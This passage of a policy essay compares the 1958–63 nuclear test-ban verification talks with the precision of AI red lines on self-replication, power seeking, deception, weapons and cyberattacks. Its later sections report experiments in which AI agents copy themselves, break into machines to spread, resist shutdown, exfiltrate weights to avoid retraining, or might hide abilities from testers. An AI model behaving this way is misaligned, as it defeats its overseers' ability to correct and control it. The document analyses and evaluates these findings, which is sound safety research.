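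Latter calculated that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of 300. Berkner, in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*, sent the panel's theoretical estimate of about 700 to the White House in March 1959. A network that could detect 5 kilotons would then miss an explosion of 3,500 kilotons:

5 × 700 = 3,500

The panel doubted that anyone could do this on such a scale. A one-kiloton explosion would need a cavity with a radius of 33 metres. For seven kilotons, engineers would have to wash a million cubic metres out of a salt dome, which would take six months to a year and cost 4 to 7 million dollars. At the same rate, a cavity for 3,500 kilotons would need about 500 million cubic metres and cost billions. The theory also predicted a signal 30 times weaker than scientists had observed from explosions of the same size in the open air, a discrepancy that remained unexplained.

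The panel's published findings mention only a factor of "ten or more". Jacobson and Stein call this grossly misleading, given the private estimates. The criticism seems harsh, because ten was the only factor based on a measurement. Two Hardtack explosions of about the same size had produced signals that differed by that factor, though nobody had tried to muffle either explosion.

The US government kept Latter's paper secret until late 1959, partly to avoid teaching the Soviet Union how to cheat. As a result, American critics of a ban argued in public about the Hardtack data, although decoupling worried them more, and supporters could not answer the decoupling argument because they had not heard it.

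Chemical explosions in a Louisiana salt mine that winter generally supported the theory, but with a factor below 300. In 1962 American officials planned to build a cavity for an explosion of only 100 tons, at a cost of 3.2 million dollars. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting construction, according to Richards and Zavales.

### Two expert meetings in 1959

In the summer of 1959 the three governments sent scientists to Technical Working Group I to fill a gap in the 1958 report: how to detect nuclear tests at high altitudes and in space. The scientists agreed in less than three weeks. TIME reported that one of their designs used five or six satellites 18,000 miles up, and another used up to ten in lower orbits, with ground stations to cover the blind spots. Nobody had yet kept a satellite as heavy as these designs required in a lasting orbit.

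The scientists had a narrow task on which their governments largely agreed. The Americans had also learned from 1958, and insisted on careful wording and a choice of systems. The Soviet Union accepted the scientists' recommendations in August 1959, but the United States did not propose treaty language until April 1961, because its agencies disagreed about how much risk to accept and few officials wanted to pay for the complete system.

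Technical Working Group II met in November and December to discuss the seismic data. It had a much harder job, since the diplomats were asking scientists to settle the dispute that had blocked their own talks. The American and Soviet scientists studied the same explosions and derived different formulas for the magnitude *M* of an explosion of *Y* kilotons:

American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

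At 20 kilotons the formulas almost agree, giving magnitudes of 4.95 and 5.07. At one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. Because weak earthquakes are common, this gap led to very different earthquake counts. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion, and the Soviet scientists estimated 3,000.

The difference came largely from the choice of data. The Soviet scientists left out the smaller explosions. They also excluded stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where a layer deep in the earth weakens the waves, and two Californian stations with low readings. The Americans used every reading and accused the Soviet scientists of distorting the numbers. The Soviet side replied that the American seismographs did not meet the 1958 specifications, but no seismograph at the time did.

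Barth studied the transcripts and found that each scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a test ban. He found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. The data were sparse enough to support either reading. A formula published in 1981 gives a magnitude of 3.92 for a one-kiloton explosion at the Nevada test site, about halfway between the two sides' figures, but the comparison is rough because seismologists used several magnitude scales.

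Latter and Bethe presented the decoupling theory together. Bethe recalled that the Soviet scientists seemed stunned that anyone thought them capable of cheating on such a scale. The meeting ended without a joint conclusion. Its report has one annex of agreed technical improvements and three with the separate views of the Soviet, British and American delegations.

### A threshold without kilotons

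On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed to ban tests in the air and under water, and underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. American scientists thought this corresponded to about 20 kilotons. Seismographs could measure magnitude, so governments could apply the limit without first settling the dispute over how many kilotons it represented. In March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold, on condition that all three powers also stopped smaller underground tests while scientists worked on better detection.

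The two sides also came closer on control posts. In May the United States asked for 21 posts in the Soviet Union in the first phase, and the Soviet side offered 15.

But the threshold would have allowed the United States larger tests than the Soviet Union. Magnitude 4.75 turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site, where the rock carries seismic waves better. An early hint came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT and reported a signal like that of a five-kiloton Rainier-type explosion. Latter did not accept the report because it lacked details. The Americans got their own evidence in December 1961 from Gnome, a three-kiloton test in New Mexico salt that produced stronger signals than the five-kiloton Logan test had.

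The Gnome nuclear test also showed how the Soviet inspection proposal could fail. The proposal limited inspectors to an area of 200 square kilometres and excluded events deeper than 60 kilometres. Seismologists placed Gnome outside the correct area and about 130 kilometres down, when it was about 350 metres deep, so under these rules the explosion would have passed for an earthquake.

### Three inspections or twenty?

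In April 1959 Khrushchev took up British prime minister Harold Macmillan's idea of a fixed number of on-site inspections a year. An inspection within the quota would need no vote, so no government could veto it. This resolved much of the dispute the experts had left open in 1958, but the two sides now had to agree on a number.

| Date | Western figure for inspections in the Soviet Union | Soviet figure |
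|---|---|---|
| Summer 1959 | No figure | 3, informally |
| February 1960 | About 20, or 30 per cent of unidentified events | No formal figure until July, then 3 |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than the earlier 12 to 20 | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |

Western delegates wanted to derive the quota from the number of unidentified events, which they called the scientific method, while Soviet delegates wanted governments to choose a number. The Western method depended on earthquake counts that kept changing. In March 1962 American and British experts expected about 125 shallow events a year in the Soviet Union at magnitude 4.75 or slightly below, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962). By July American officials had cut the estimate for events above magnitude 4.75 to about 40, because the old estimates relied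 on records from 1932 and 1936.

That summer the Americans expected only 10 to 15 of these events to remain unidentified. If there were 12, three inspections would cover a quarter of them and nine would cover three quarters. Seismologists could estimate these fractions, but seismology could not determine which one was enough to deter cheating, so the Soviet side was right that the choice was political. But it never showed that three was a sensible choice, and its real concern was probably to keep foreigners out.

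### The treaty of August 1963

The three powers had stopped testing soon after the talks began, but the Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later. The Geneva conference ended in January 1962, and its work moved to a subcommittee of the new Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, *The period of the conference on the discontinuance of Nuclear Weapon tests*, 1970). After the Cuban missile crisis that October, both sides made new offers. The Soviet government suggested sealed automatic stations on its territory but would accept only three, while the Americans wanted at least seven.

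By then an agreement on inspections might not have been enough to secure a comprehensive ban. Jacobson and Stein seriously doubt that the US Senate would have approved the comprehensive treaty the American government was proposing. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July, gave up on a comprehensive ban within days and initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July. Foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

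The treaty has five short articles and no control posts, inspectors or international organisation. Each government could watch for explosions in the air and the sea from outside the other's territory, because sound waves and radioactive debris travel far. Only underground tests required people to tell explosions from earthquakes and visit the sites that remained in doubt. Governments left those tests out, which removed the main need for the Geneva system. They accepted some risk in space, since the United States signed before its detection satellites were in orbit.

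The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. American military chiefs supported it on condition that an extensive underground programme continued. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

### Did the experts help or hinder?

The Conference of Experts got the governments to negotiate. Press, in *Scientific Aspects of the Nuclear Test*, describes an attempt to give diplomats a scientific basis for negotiation. He was a seismologist in the 1959 delegation, so he had a stake in the idea, but Jacobson and Stein also think that the divided American government might never have negotiated without the experts' report. The experts' design gave diplomats quantities to bargain over, and by 1960 the two sides' proposals for the first phase in the Soviet Union differed by only six posts. The dispute also brought funding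 for seismology, including for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations that later helped identify underground tests.

The case against the experts is that their figures looked more certain than they were. The five-kiloton limit became a test of whether a ban was safe, although no government had chosen it. When the estimate rose to 20 kilotons, opponents of a ban could present a correction based on two explosions as proof that the whole plan had failed. Soviet diplomats defended the original report as if it were binding, which made it hard to trade more posts for fewer inspections, even though the parts of any control system depend on each other.

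False precision did damage, but it probably did not prevent a comprehensive ban. The pessimistic estimates of 1959 were badly wrong. An American seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s the figure was about zero, because scientists had found that earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions do. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963. Yet governments did not agree on the text of a comprehensive treaty until 1996, much later than they should have if measurement had been the main obstacle. Soviet secrecy and the wish of many American officials to keep testing were at least as important.

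### Lessons for other expert proposals

Experts should show how their conclusions change if a measurement is wrong. Suppose the 1958 report had assumed 1,000 relevant earthquakes a year and given results for three identification rates. It would have shown 100 earthquakes left unidentified at a rate of 90 per cent, 300 at 70 per cent and 500 at 50 per cent. Governments could then have discussed in advance what to do if the rate turned out to be low.

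They should also offer more than one design, give the cost and risk of each, and let governments decide how much risk to accept. The scientists who discussed space tests in 1959 came closer to this than those who met in 1958. But their report went unused in Washington for well over a year, so officials need to work on the choice while the experts are meeting.

Someone should try to defeat a scheme before its authors publish it. Latter found the Geneva system's most serious weakness within about five months, using pencil and paper, at the request of a man who opposed the ban. If the conference had organised such an attempt itself, its report could have described the method's limits and the experiments needed to test it.

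A proposal also needs a procedure for handling new evidence. In March 1959 the negotiators agreed to review the control system two years after a treaty took effect. They had no rule for evidence that arrived before then, and it took them until November to bring their scientists together to discuss the Hardtack data.

Finally, it helps to have a narrower agreement ready that each side can check by itself. Senator Albert Gore suggested leaving underground tests out of the ban in November 1958, but the American and British governments did not present a full draft of a partial treaty until August 1962. The Soviet Union rejected it. When Khrushchev changed his mind the following summer, the negotiators in Moscow took up that draft and finished in ten days.

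## Are the red lines on self-replication and loss of control precise enough to use?

The AI dialogues have not yet produced a rule as clear as the one in the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Their best-known attempt is the Beijing statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Two of its five red lines deal with weapons and cyberattacks. The other three deal with loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably predict or steer what an AI system does:

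- On replication and improvement, a system must not be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and also "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".
- On power seeking, a system must not "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
- On deception, a system must not be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross one of the other lines.

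The signatories knew the lines were unfinished. They called the list "non-exhaustive" and asked for methods to "operationalize" the lines before systems had any real chance of crossing them. A year later Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the conveners, was still calling for investment in research to define red lines, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN agency for communications technology.

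### What the wording leaves open

The red line on replication covers what a system is able to do, while the one on power seeking covers only what it does. Copying a folder of files to another computer and starting a program there is ordinary work for anyone who runs servers, and AI agents can do much of it. Banning the ability to replicate would therefore rule out a useful skill, even in systems that never misuse it. Banning only the act of replication would allow the skill, but inspectors could not establish a breach until a copy was running.

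"Able to" can also refer either to a model's skill or to its circumstances. A model that a company keeps inside a secure data centre may have no access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so it can't copy itself however skilled it is. If a thief runs the same weights on an ordinary server, the model may be able to copy itself. The choice of meaning determines whether an inspector would test the model or check the company's computer security. For an open-weight model, only skill matters, because anyone can give it access to its own weights.

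The exception for human "approval and assistance" is harder to apply. If an engineer tells a system to copy itself and then goes home, the engineer has approved the copy but not helped to make it. The system has crossed the line if the exception requires both approval and assistance, but not if either is enough. The statement also doesn't specify whose approval counts, so a criminal's order to a model to spread across hacked computers could count as explicit approval.

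The Beijing line also covers new systems of similar ability, which closes a loophole, since a model could otherwise train a successor instead of copying its files. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested several such routes with small language models, including one in which the parent teaches a child model from the parent's own samples. The small models could replicate and evolve. Leading large models can write such replicators, but reproducing themselves by teaching offspring is still too difficult and expensive. The Beijing line would not stop a large model from writing a small replicator, because the replicator is far weaker than the model that wrote it. The line would cover the replicator itself, because its offspring are similar to it.

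"Unduly" allows some increases in power without specifying which. Suppose an online shop's AI agent rents ten extra servers before a sale because it predicts more customers. The agent now controls more computing power, and the owner is probably pleased. But if it pays for the servers using a password it found in an employee's files, the owner has good reason to object. A usable red line could list specific actions, such as using credentials that nobody assigned to the system or blocking a shutdown.

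Even a specific list would need well-designed tests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. In one, researchers put 16 models into invented crises where the models faced shutdown, and found that models resisted. But the models sometimes reasoned about the good of the organisation rather than their own survival, and the scenario offered no harmless way to preserve their goal. The result could reflect a drive for self-preservation, or just an attempt to solve the problem the researchers had set.

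"Consistently" is a better choice of word than it looks. Suppose a model hides a dangerous ability in 30 per cent of tests, at random. Regulators who run ten tests will almost certainly see the ability at least once. A model that hides it in 95 per cent of tests has about a 60 per cent chance of getting through all ten:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Regulators could use this to set a threshold. If they run 20 tests and want a 99 per cent chance of seeing the ability at least once, they can tolerate a model that hides it up to 79 per cent of the time, because 0.79²⁰ is about 0.01. The calculation fails if the hiding is not random, for example because the model behaves differently whenever it detects a test.

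To prove deception, someone also has to know what the model can really do, because a model that fooled every tester would pass. Researchers could train a hidden ability into a model and ask independent testers to find it. This would at least show how often testers miss such an ability.

### What the Shanghai statement added

In July 2025 the IDAIS signatories in Shanghai called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take. They wanted an international body to coordinate standards and verification, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. They also asked governments to require safety tests before release and monitoring before and after it. The emphasis had moved from AI's abilities to behaviour that outsiders can check.

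This change makes the lines easier to accept. Companies could keep selling systems that manage servers, and developers would not have to prove that a system lacks an ability. Proving that is very hard because a better prompt or tool may bring the ability out.

But behaviour depends heavily on circumstances. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus, a model made by the US company Anthropic, on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. In test scenarios, the model then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. A regulator who had tested only the control condition would have greatly underestimated how often the model might do this.

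The demand for verifiable red lines also conflicts with the signatories' own warning that some current systems show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts at control. If the warning is right, a system might behave well during an inspection and differently afterwards, so inspectors would need to watch it in use as well as in a laboratory.

Some of the choices are political. Dong, of Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that scientists can determine which capabilities to test, what evidence to require and how to check it without exposing trade secrets. But she considers it naive to expect verification to remove politics completely, and where to place the red lines is one of her examples of a political choice.

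### How researchers measure self-replication

To test for self-replication, researchers connect a model to a program that lets it run commands on a computer. They give it a task and check whether a working copy is running at the end. The copy needs its own weights and its own version of the program, or it will stop when the original does.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, ran such a test at Fudan University in Shanghai. They used two open-weight models, one American (Meta's Llama 3.1 70B) and one Chinese (Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B). They told each system to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and then did not intervene. Some runs took more than 30 steps. The Qwen system succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama system in five of ten, and neither ever refused. In one failed run, the system shut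 down its own model server, apparently to free a connection that its copy needed.

Ten trials leave the true success rates very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 60 to 98 per cent for Qwen and 24 to 76 per cent for Llama.

The conditions were also easy. The system started in the folder that held its own files, the computer had enough processors to run two copies, and nobody tried to stop it. The researchers also showed that a system could copy itself to escape a shutdown, but they had added code that ordered it to replicate when the shutdown signal came. They warn that AI systems could eventually form a species and collude against people. Their trials are weak evidence for that, since the systems were following instructions, but they show that a model anyone could download was able to copy itself. Xudong Pan, the first author, signed the Shanghai statement the following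 year, according to International Dialogues on AI Safety's published list.

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published RepliBench, which divides replication into smaller tasks. The tasks cover four areas: obtaining resources such as computing power, getting a model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing them elsewhere, and staying in operation there. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The model got credit for a task if any of ten attempts succeeded.

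These results led to a dispute about whether models had crossed the line. In a follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the Fudan team argued that other evaluators had tested only separate skills. The team ran the first test of the whole task and concluded that systems had already crossed the red line. Uuk and colleagues called the question "speculative" because they rated the follow-up as weak evidence that models can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't.

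The two results are compatible. Suppose replication requires success in all four of RepliBench's areas, and a model has an independent 50 per cent chance of success in each. It would then replicate only about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). The Fudan systems completed their task more often because it left out the hardest parts, such as obtaining another computer and avoiding detection.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published a harder test. The agent had to break into a second computer through a weakness the researchers had planted, then install a working copy of a model on it.

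| Model that carried out the task | Working copy, leaving out refusals | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, open-weight | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, open-weight | 33% | 27% |

The difference between the last two columns matters for the red lines. GPT-5.4, from the US company OpenAI, refused in 46 of its 82 runs. A regulator interested in ability would use its 33 per cent figure, and one interested in behaviour would use its 15 per cent figure. Both figures could change if the task were described differently, since the researchers sometimes got round the Qwen models' refusals that way.

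The researchers also gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a computer in Canada. Over 2 hours and 41 minutes it copied itself to a machine in the United States, from there to one in Finland, and then to one in India. Each copy broke into the next machine without human help.

The targets were much easier to break into than most real ones. Each had a simple flaw and no defences, and the agent knew its address. Each also had the expensive processors that a large model needs, which few computers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle to replication outside tests. They also cite the UK institute's finding that models' success rate on its replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, and that none tried to replicate spontaneously. Most of the evidence that models do try comes from situations designed to provoke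 them to.

### The framework from Shanghai

The risk framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI comes closest to a working version of the red lines. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), its newsletter on the 2025 World AI Conference, lists seven risk areas, including self-replication, strategic deception, and AI research that runs without human control. Each area has a red line and an early-warning threshold, which Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, calls a yellow line. Officials could agree in advance to test a model more closely when it reaches the yellow line, whereas a single line would force them to choose between doing nothing and stopping the model altogether.

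A technical report that accompanied the framework tested 18 leading models for signs that they had crossed either kind of line. An updated version, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), defines self-replication as an agent putting a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica must include the model's weights, its program and the software it needs to run.

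The testers give an agent the job of keeping an online AI service running as demand changes, and check whether it deploys copies of itself. A new scenario adds an automatic process that regularly shuts down parts of the service to save resources. This setup comes closer to a test of behaviour than the Fudan experiment did, because the agent is assigned to maintain a service.

The framework's definition is much clearer than the Beijing line, and the two can lead to different verdicts on the same event:

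| Event | Beijing line | Shanghai framework's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 copies itself on one computer after researchers tell it to (Fudan) | Crossed if people must both approve and assist; not crossed if their order is enough | Not met, because the copy is on the same machine |
| Claude Opus 4.6 installs Qwen3.5 on a hacked computer (Palisade) | Probably not crossed, because the copy is of a different and weaker model | Not met, because the agent did not copy itself |
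| Qwen3.6 copies itself from Canada to India (Palisade) | Depends on the same question about approval | Met, unless one opening instruction counts as supervision |

The 81 per cent success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 is the most alarming result in the Palisade study, but it probably doesn't count as self-replication under either text. The agent had no access to its own weights, so the researchers gave it another model's to copy. The result still matters because it shows what a model with similar skills could do if someone released or stole its weights. Officials in a crisis would need to understand the difference between a model copying itself and copying another model before they accused a company of crossing a red line.

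Governments could not simply adopt the companies' rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

### Does the line on self-improvement already forbid current practice?

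Anthropic uses its model Claude to help develop new versions of Claude. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing reported by Infobae. In a post that month on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

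A reader could conclude that Anthropic has already crossed the Beijing line. Claude does much of the work of "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", which the line explicitly covers. People can't give explicit approval to every improvement when a model writes nearly all the code, and they provide less assistance as the model leads more of the research. The line also applies to systems that are *able to* improve themselves without people, so a system could still cross it under human supervision.

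Another reader could draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures. Anthropic's staff direct and review Claude's work, and people still lead about three-quarters of the research. A new version appears only because the company decides to train and release it. Claude's development therefore has the human approval and assistance that the red line requires. Doing a large share of the work under supervision also doesn't prove that Claude could do all of it alone.

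The first reader thinks people have to approve each improvement, while the second thinks approving each new model is enough. Better data on Claude's share of the work would not settle this disagreement. Neither reading seems to give a sensible result. The first might forbid any developer from accepting AI-written code that nobody had checked line by line. Under the second, Claude could lead all of the research and the company would still comply, as long as managers approved each new model and gave some help.

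The share of research could serve as an early-warning threshold, with a separate red line for training a new model without a named person's approval. Governments would still need a better way to measure that share, because the 26 per cent estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A regulator using it would depend partly on the systems it was examining.

To test directly for the ability described in the Beijing line, researchers could give a model a fixed amount of computing power and time, allow no human help, and compare the system it produced with the original. Running this test on a leading model would be expensive, and could be dangerous if the model succeeded.

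### Is a vague line useless?

If two careful readers can disagree about whether a company has crossed a red line, a government could probably claim to respect that line whatever its laboratories did. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda, proposes that experts prepare legally precise wording that policymakers could introduce immediately, with a way to update the technical details as the science changes. It mentions existing draft treaties as a starting point.

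Supporters of the Beijing statement can reply that its breadth let both sides sign. The signatories included Bengio and Hinton, as well as the chief executive of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Executives would probably have been much less willing to sign a text with a pass mark that their own models might fail. The broad wording also gave researchers something to test. Pan and colleagues justified their experiment partly by noting that international consensus statements often include self-replication among the red lines.

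The reply is convincing for thresholds, where national interests differ. A strict limit on self-improvement would constrain the country whose laboratories had automated the most research. But both sides are concerned about self-improvement. According to Concordia AI, Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed China's Politburo on AI, warned at the 2025 Shanghai conference that AI in charge of its own training could go beyond human control.

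But many of the gaps have nothing to do with rivalry between China and the West. Neither government gains much from a red line that lets a criminal's approval count, or that leaves unclear whether a copy on the same computer is a breach. The scientists could have settled these points without losing signatures. Leaving them open risked a dispute like the one after 1958 over who could order an inspection.

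### How ready are the lines?

The six readiness questions give these results for the three lines on loss of control:

| Question | What the Beijing statement contains | What could help to fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is banned or required? | Three short lines with their main terms undefined | The Shanghai framework's definition of self-replication |
| At what threshold? | No figures, only "unduly" and "consistently" | The framework's early-warning thresholds and red lines, as a Chinese proposal |
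| By what measurement, and with what error? | A call to develop methods | Replication tests, mostly with fewer than 50 usable runs per model and no agreed error rates |
| Who checks, and with what access? | Developers prove compliance to regulators, and an international audit checks national rules; no terms of access | The international body that the Shanghai signatories proposed |
| What follows a breach? | Countries with weak rules lose access to global markets; no set penalty for a developer | Nothing agreed |
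| Is there a text that officials could table? | A public statement | Draft treaties from outside the dialogues |

The red line on self-replication is the closest to ready because researchers can repeat the experiments cheaply, whereas the scientists of 1958 had only one underground nuclear test, Rainier, to work from. With 400 runs, researchers could estimate a success rate to within about 5 percentage points. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so 20 pairs of machines could finish all 400 in about a day. Renting the computers to test a small open-weight model would cost less than 2,000 dollars at the prices they give.

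More runs would not show whether a model was hiding its ability or how it would perform against well-defended targets. They also would not settle whose approval counts. The scientists could settle that at their next meeting by adding a sentence to the red line.

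## Are the red lines on weapons and cyberattacks precise enough to use?

The other two red lines in the Beijing statement mainly concern people who use AI to do harm. IDAIS worded them as follows:

- On weapons, a system must not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". It also must not breach the international bans on biological and chemical weapons.
- On cyberattacks, a system must not be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

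### Existing law and missing numbers

Part of the red line on weapons rests on existing treaties, which gives it an advantage over the lines on loss of control. China and the United States have both joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which ban such weapons, so negotiators would not have to argue over what a biological weapon is.

But the conventions bind governments, so an AI system cannot violate them. The signatories presumably meant that a system must not carry out or assist work that the conventions forbid. Both conventions require member governments to prohibit such work on their own territory, so lawyers could extend those national laws to AI developers. They would still have to decide how much help counts, since a chatbot that repeats a school textbook to someone planning a poisoning has helped him, but too little to justify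 banning the model.

The signatories did not say how large an increase in ability counts as "substantially", or whose ability they meant. The same model might help a student enormously but not help an experienced chemist at all. The word "design" is also narrow, so a model that coached someone through making a weapon from a published design might not cross the line. The biological and chemical weapons conventions don't cover nuclear weapons or radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material, so only the vague wording about designing weapons applies to them.

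The red line on cyberattacks refers to no treaty, and it depends even more on a missing number, the threshold for a serious attack. Suppose an AI agent steals $500 from each of 20,000 people, for a total of $10 million. The red line doesn't specify whether this is one serious attack or 20,000 minor ones. If a criminal approves each theft, the agent is no longer acting autonomously, and the losses might not count at all.

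Testers also can't measure financial losses in advance, because these depend on the victim's backups and how quickly its staff react. They would need a substitute measure, such as whether a model can take over a mock company network of agreed difficulty without human help.

### What the London signatories asked for

In April 2026 the IDAIS signatories in London returned to both dangers with a list of precautions. The full text, which Tsinghua AIR published in Chinese and English, contains these main measures:

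| Measure | Who would carry it out | Threshold | Existing model to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models before release, and delay release where necessary | Governments and developers jointly | Cyber capability levels, still to be set | Companies' voluntary safety frameworks |
| Control access to the most dangerous capabilities | Developers, with government support | "Most advanced" cyber and "high-consequence" biological capabilities, both undefined | Identity checks and trusted-access programmes |
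| Build national capacity to evaluate models | Leading AI countries, each at home | None needed to start | The UK AI Security Institute |
| Filter dangerous biology out of the training data of open-weight models | Developers and researchers | "High-consequence" knowledge, undefined | Research methods that still need tests at production scale |
| Set up oversight in tiers | "Relevant authorities", unnamed | No number of tiers or limits between them | Biosafety levels for laboratories |
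| Screen all orders for synthetic DNA | Governments and experts | No list of sequences or minimum length | National screening rules |

The signatories also want governments to protect critical infrastructure, share information about threats, modernise old software and invest in biological defences. These policies are sensible, but a government can pursue most of them without an agreement.

The most ambitious item is the thresholds for testing and delay, which the signatories want governments to put into a "legal compact" rather than rely on voluntary promises alone. "Compact" could mean a treaty, a national law or a contract between a government and a company. The Chinese version uses a word that usually means contract (契约). The choice matters in a crisis because lawyers could draft a contract much faster than legislatures could ratify a treaty.

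It is also unclear where governments and developers would meet to set the thresholds. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* proposes a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts decide which capabilities need limits. The forum would need members who don't profit from a high threshold.

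Under staged access controls, a developer would first give a powerful model to "validated defenders" so they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software before criminals could use the model to find them. The signatories don't say whether defenders in another country would qualify. If an American company helped American banks first and Chinese banks much later, Beijing could reasonably see the programme as giving its rival a head start.

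Biosafety levels are an attractive template for AI oversight, but tiers for AI would need to regulate who may use a model as well as how the developer stores it. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, and each level adds stricter equipment and training. These levels keep dangerous organisms inside a building, whereas a company usually builds an AI model for many people to use.

The English and Chinese versions of the statement differ in ways a diplomat would notice. In English, the signatories ask states to "commit to prevention efforts", while in Chinese they ask states to commit to working together on prevention. The stakes in the closing appeal are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. The figures are rhetorical, but the mismatch suggests that nobody checked the versions as carefully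 as a treaty would require.

### Screening DNA orders

DNA screening is the London measure closest to being ready. Biologists routinely order custom DNA from specialised companies. A company that screens orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. Inspectors could test compliance by placing trial orders under controlled conditions.

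This measure doesn't require anyone to evaluate an AI system, and it applies equally whether a customer used a closed model, an open-weight model or a book. Governments would still need to agree on which sequences to flag, the shortest order that companies must screen, and what happens to a company that doesn't screen. They would also need many countries to join, because a customer refused by one company can try another abroad.

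Voluntary precautions leave gaps. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that the company blocked them voluntarily and that US rules on DNA screening have gaps.

Chinese and Western experts have also signed the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* from NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The signatories include Bengio, Yao, two other Chinese scientists and a representative of Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA. They set no thresholds, but they warn that AI could help people get around screening, so any agreed list would need regular updates.

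### From rival states to a shared threat

The Beijing red line on weapons refers to "actors", which can include governments. The London signatories focus on non-state actors, from terrorist groups to lone individuals. Their proposals are easier to negotiate because neither Washington nor Beijing wants a terrorist to obtain a biological weapon, and neither would have to admit that its own agencies plan cyberattacks.

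But this approach leaves out state-backed hackers, who are some of the most capable attackers. *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) reports that they are using AI to work at remarkable speed and scale. A government that promised to stop criminals could still let its own hackers use the same tools.

The definitions of a non-state actor also differ. The English footnote covers "non-governmental entities", while the Chinese one covers actors without government authorisation. A private company that breaks into foreign networks under a government contract would therefore meet the English definition but not the Chinese one. Washington and Beijing would probably argue about this kind of company after a serious attack.

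### How researchers measure uplift

A model's knowledge alone doesn't show how much it helps someone, because that person might have done as well with a search engine. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three ways to test for misuse. Researchers can give a model automated questions, ask experts to probe it for dangerous answers, or run a trial with people.

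Only the trial measures uplift directly. Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and assign them at random to two groups. Both groups get the same task, the same time and access to the internet, but only one can use AI models. Graders then score the results without knowing which group produced them. If the groups are large enough, a difference in success is probably due to the models.

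*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on five tasks that modelled the process of building a virus. The 77 people in the AI group used leading models with some safety filters switched off.

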